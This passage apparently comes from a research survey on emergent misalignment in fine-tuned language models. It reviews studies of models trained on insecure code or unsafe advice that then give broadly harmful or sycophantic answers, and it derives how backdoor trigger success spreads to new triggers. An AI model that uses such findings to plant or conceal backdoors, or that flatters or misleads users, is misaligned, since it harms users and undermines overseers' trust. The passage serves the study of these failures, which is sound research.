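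Nadaf's results also include a failed replication. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the original questions 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. Under the persona explanation, the models trained on insecure code should be misaligned more often. He describes an alternative in which broad misalignment is a by-product of training, because some weights that help with the narrow task also affect other answers. This resembles the explanation for why clean fine-tuning can erode a backdoor, which also involves shared weights.

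### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured closeness before fine-tuning, as the distance in the model's internal activity between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer in each case, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal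 activity before fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores afterwards.

Misalignment also depended on the format of the training data. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Format should matter less if models were only inferring from the data that its author was bad. The directions associated with misalignment were similar across models trained on different kinds of advice, but almost unrelated between models trained on medical advice and models trained on insecure code.

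These findings are clearer evidence against a uniform switch of persona than against personas altogether, since a model could learn a persona that becomes more active as a prompt gets closer to the training data. Nadaf's result and that of Li, Dai and colleagues can both be correct, because Nadaf found shared directions in a model before fine-tuning, whereas Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions from separately fine-tuned models.

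The distance between a model's internal representations of prompts may also help explain when a behaviour stays tied to its trigger. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, each under one of 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as a behaviour's rate under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt's representation was further from that of the model's default setting. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

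The group then trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they later taught it sycophancy under that prompt, the difference was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the first step. Matching the playful prompt to three other personas instead also reduced the difference, to between 11 and 14 points, so some of the effect may come from the extra training rather than from closeness to the default.

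### What a theory of extrapolation would need

A theory of these effects would need a rule for choosing among models that fit m equally well. The rule would depend on how the pretrained model represents inputs and on which solutions the training method tends to produce, including the effect of random seeds. The theory would also need to define which test inputs it covers and which outputs count as the same response. Backdoor risk compares the model's answer with the attacker's output, so it is undefined for a misaligned answer to a question the attacker never considered.

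Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that such a theory could try to explain. They trained five language models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often the behaviour appeared there (p) and on another topic (p′). Over many training settings, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p′) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

where α and β are constants for each pair of topics, and Φ is again the Gaussian distribution function.

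The linear classifier from the earlier sections gives a relation of the same form for two triggers. Suppose the original trigger adds e to the score and a new one adds ce. As before, σ_w is the standard deviation of the score within a class, and clean accuracy is Φ(u), where u is the average clean score divided by σ_w. The original trigger then succeeds with probability p = Φ(e/σ_w − u) and the new one with probability p′ = Φ(ce/σ_w − u). Eliminating e gives

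Φ⁻¹(p′) = c Φ⁻¹(p) − (1 − c)u

If u stays fixed, stronger training on the original trigger moves the success rates of the original and new triggers along one line. The line's slope, c, measures how well the new trigger matches the direction the model learned. With c = 0.6 and a clean accuracy of 84%, the new trigger succeeds 34% of the time when the original succeeds 50% of the time, and 84% when the original succeeds 99%.

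Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar separation between how strongly a model learns a behaviour and how far the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the same line, but changing which layers they trained could alter its slope. When models learned unsafe medical advice, the slope for advice on home repairs was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 if only the last three were. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

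The group could also use the lines to make some predictions for models it had left out of the fit. The median share of variance explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice, and one model had a slope of 0.16 on a pair of topics where the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The group measured the slopes on models that had already learned the behaviour. To predict the spread in advance, a theory would have to derive the slopes from quantities available before fine-tuning, such as the distances that Li, Dai and colleagues measured.
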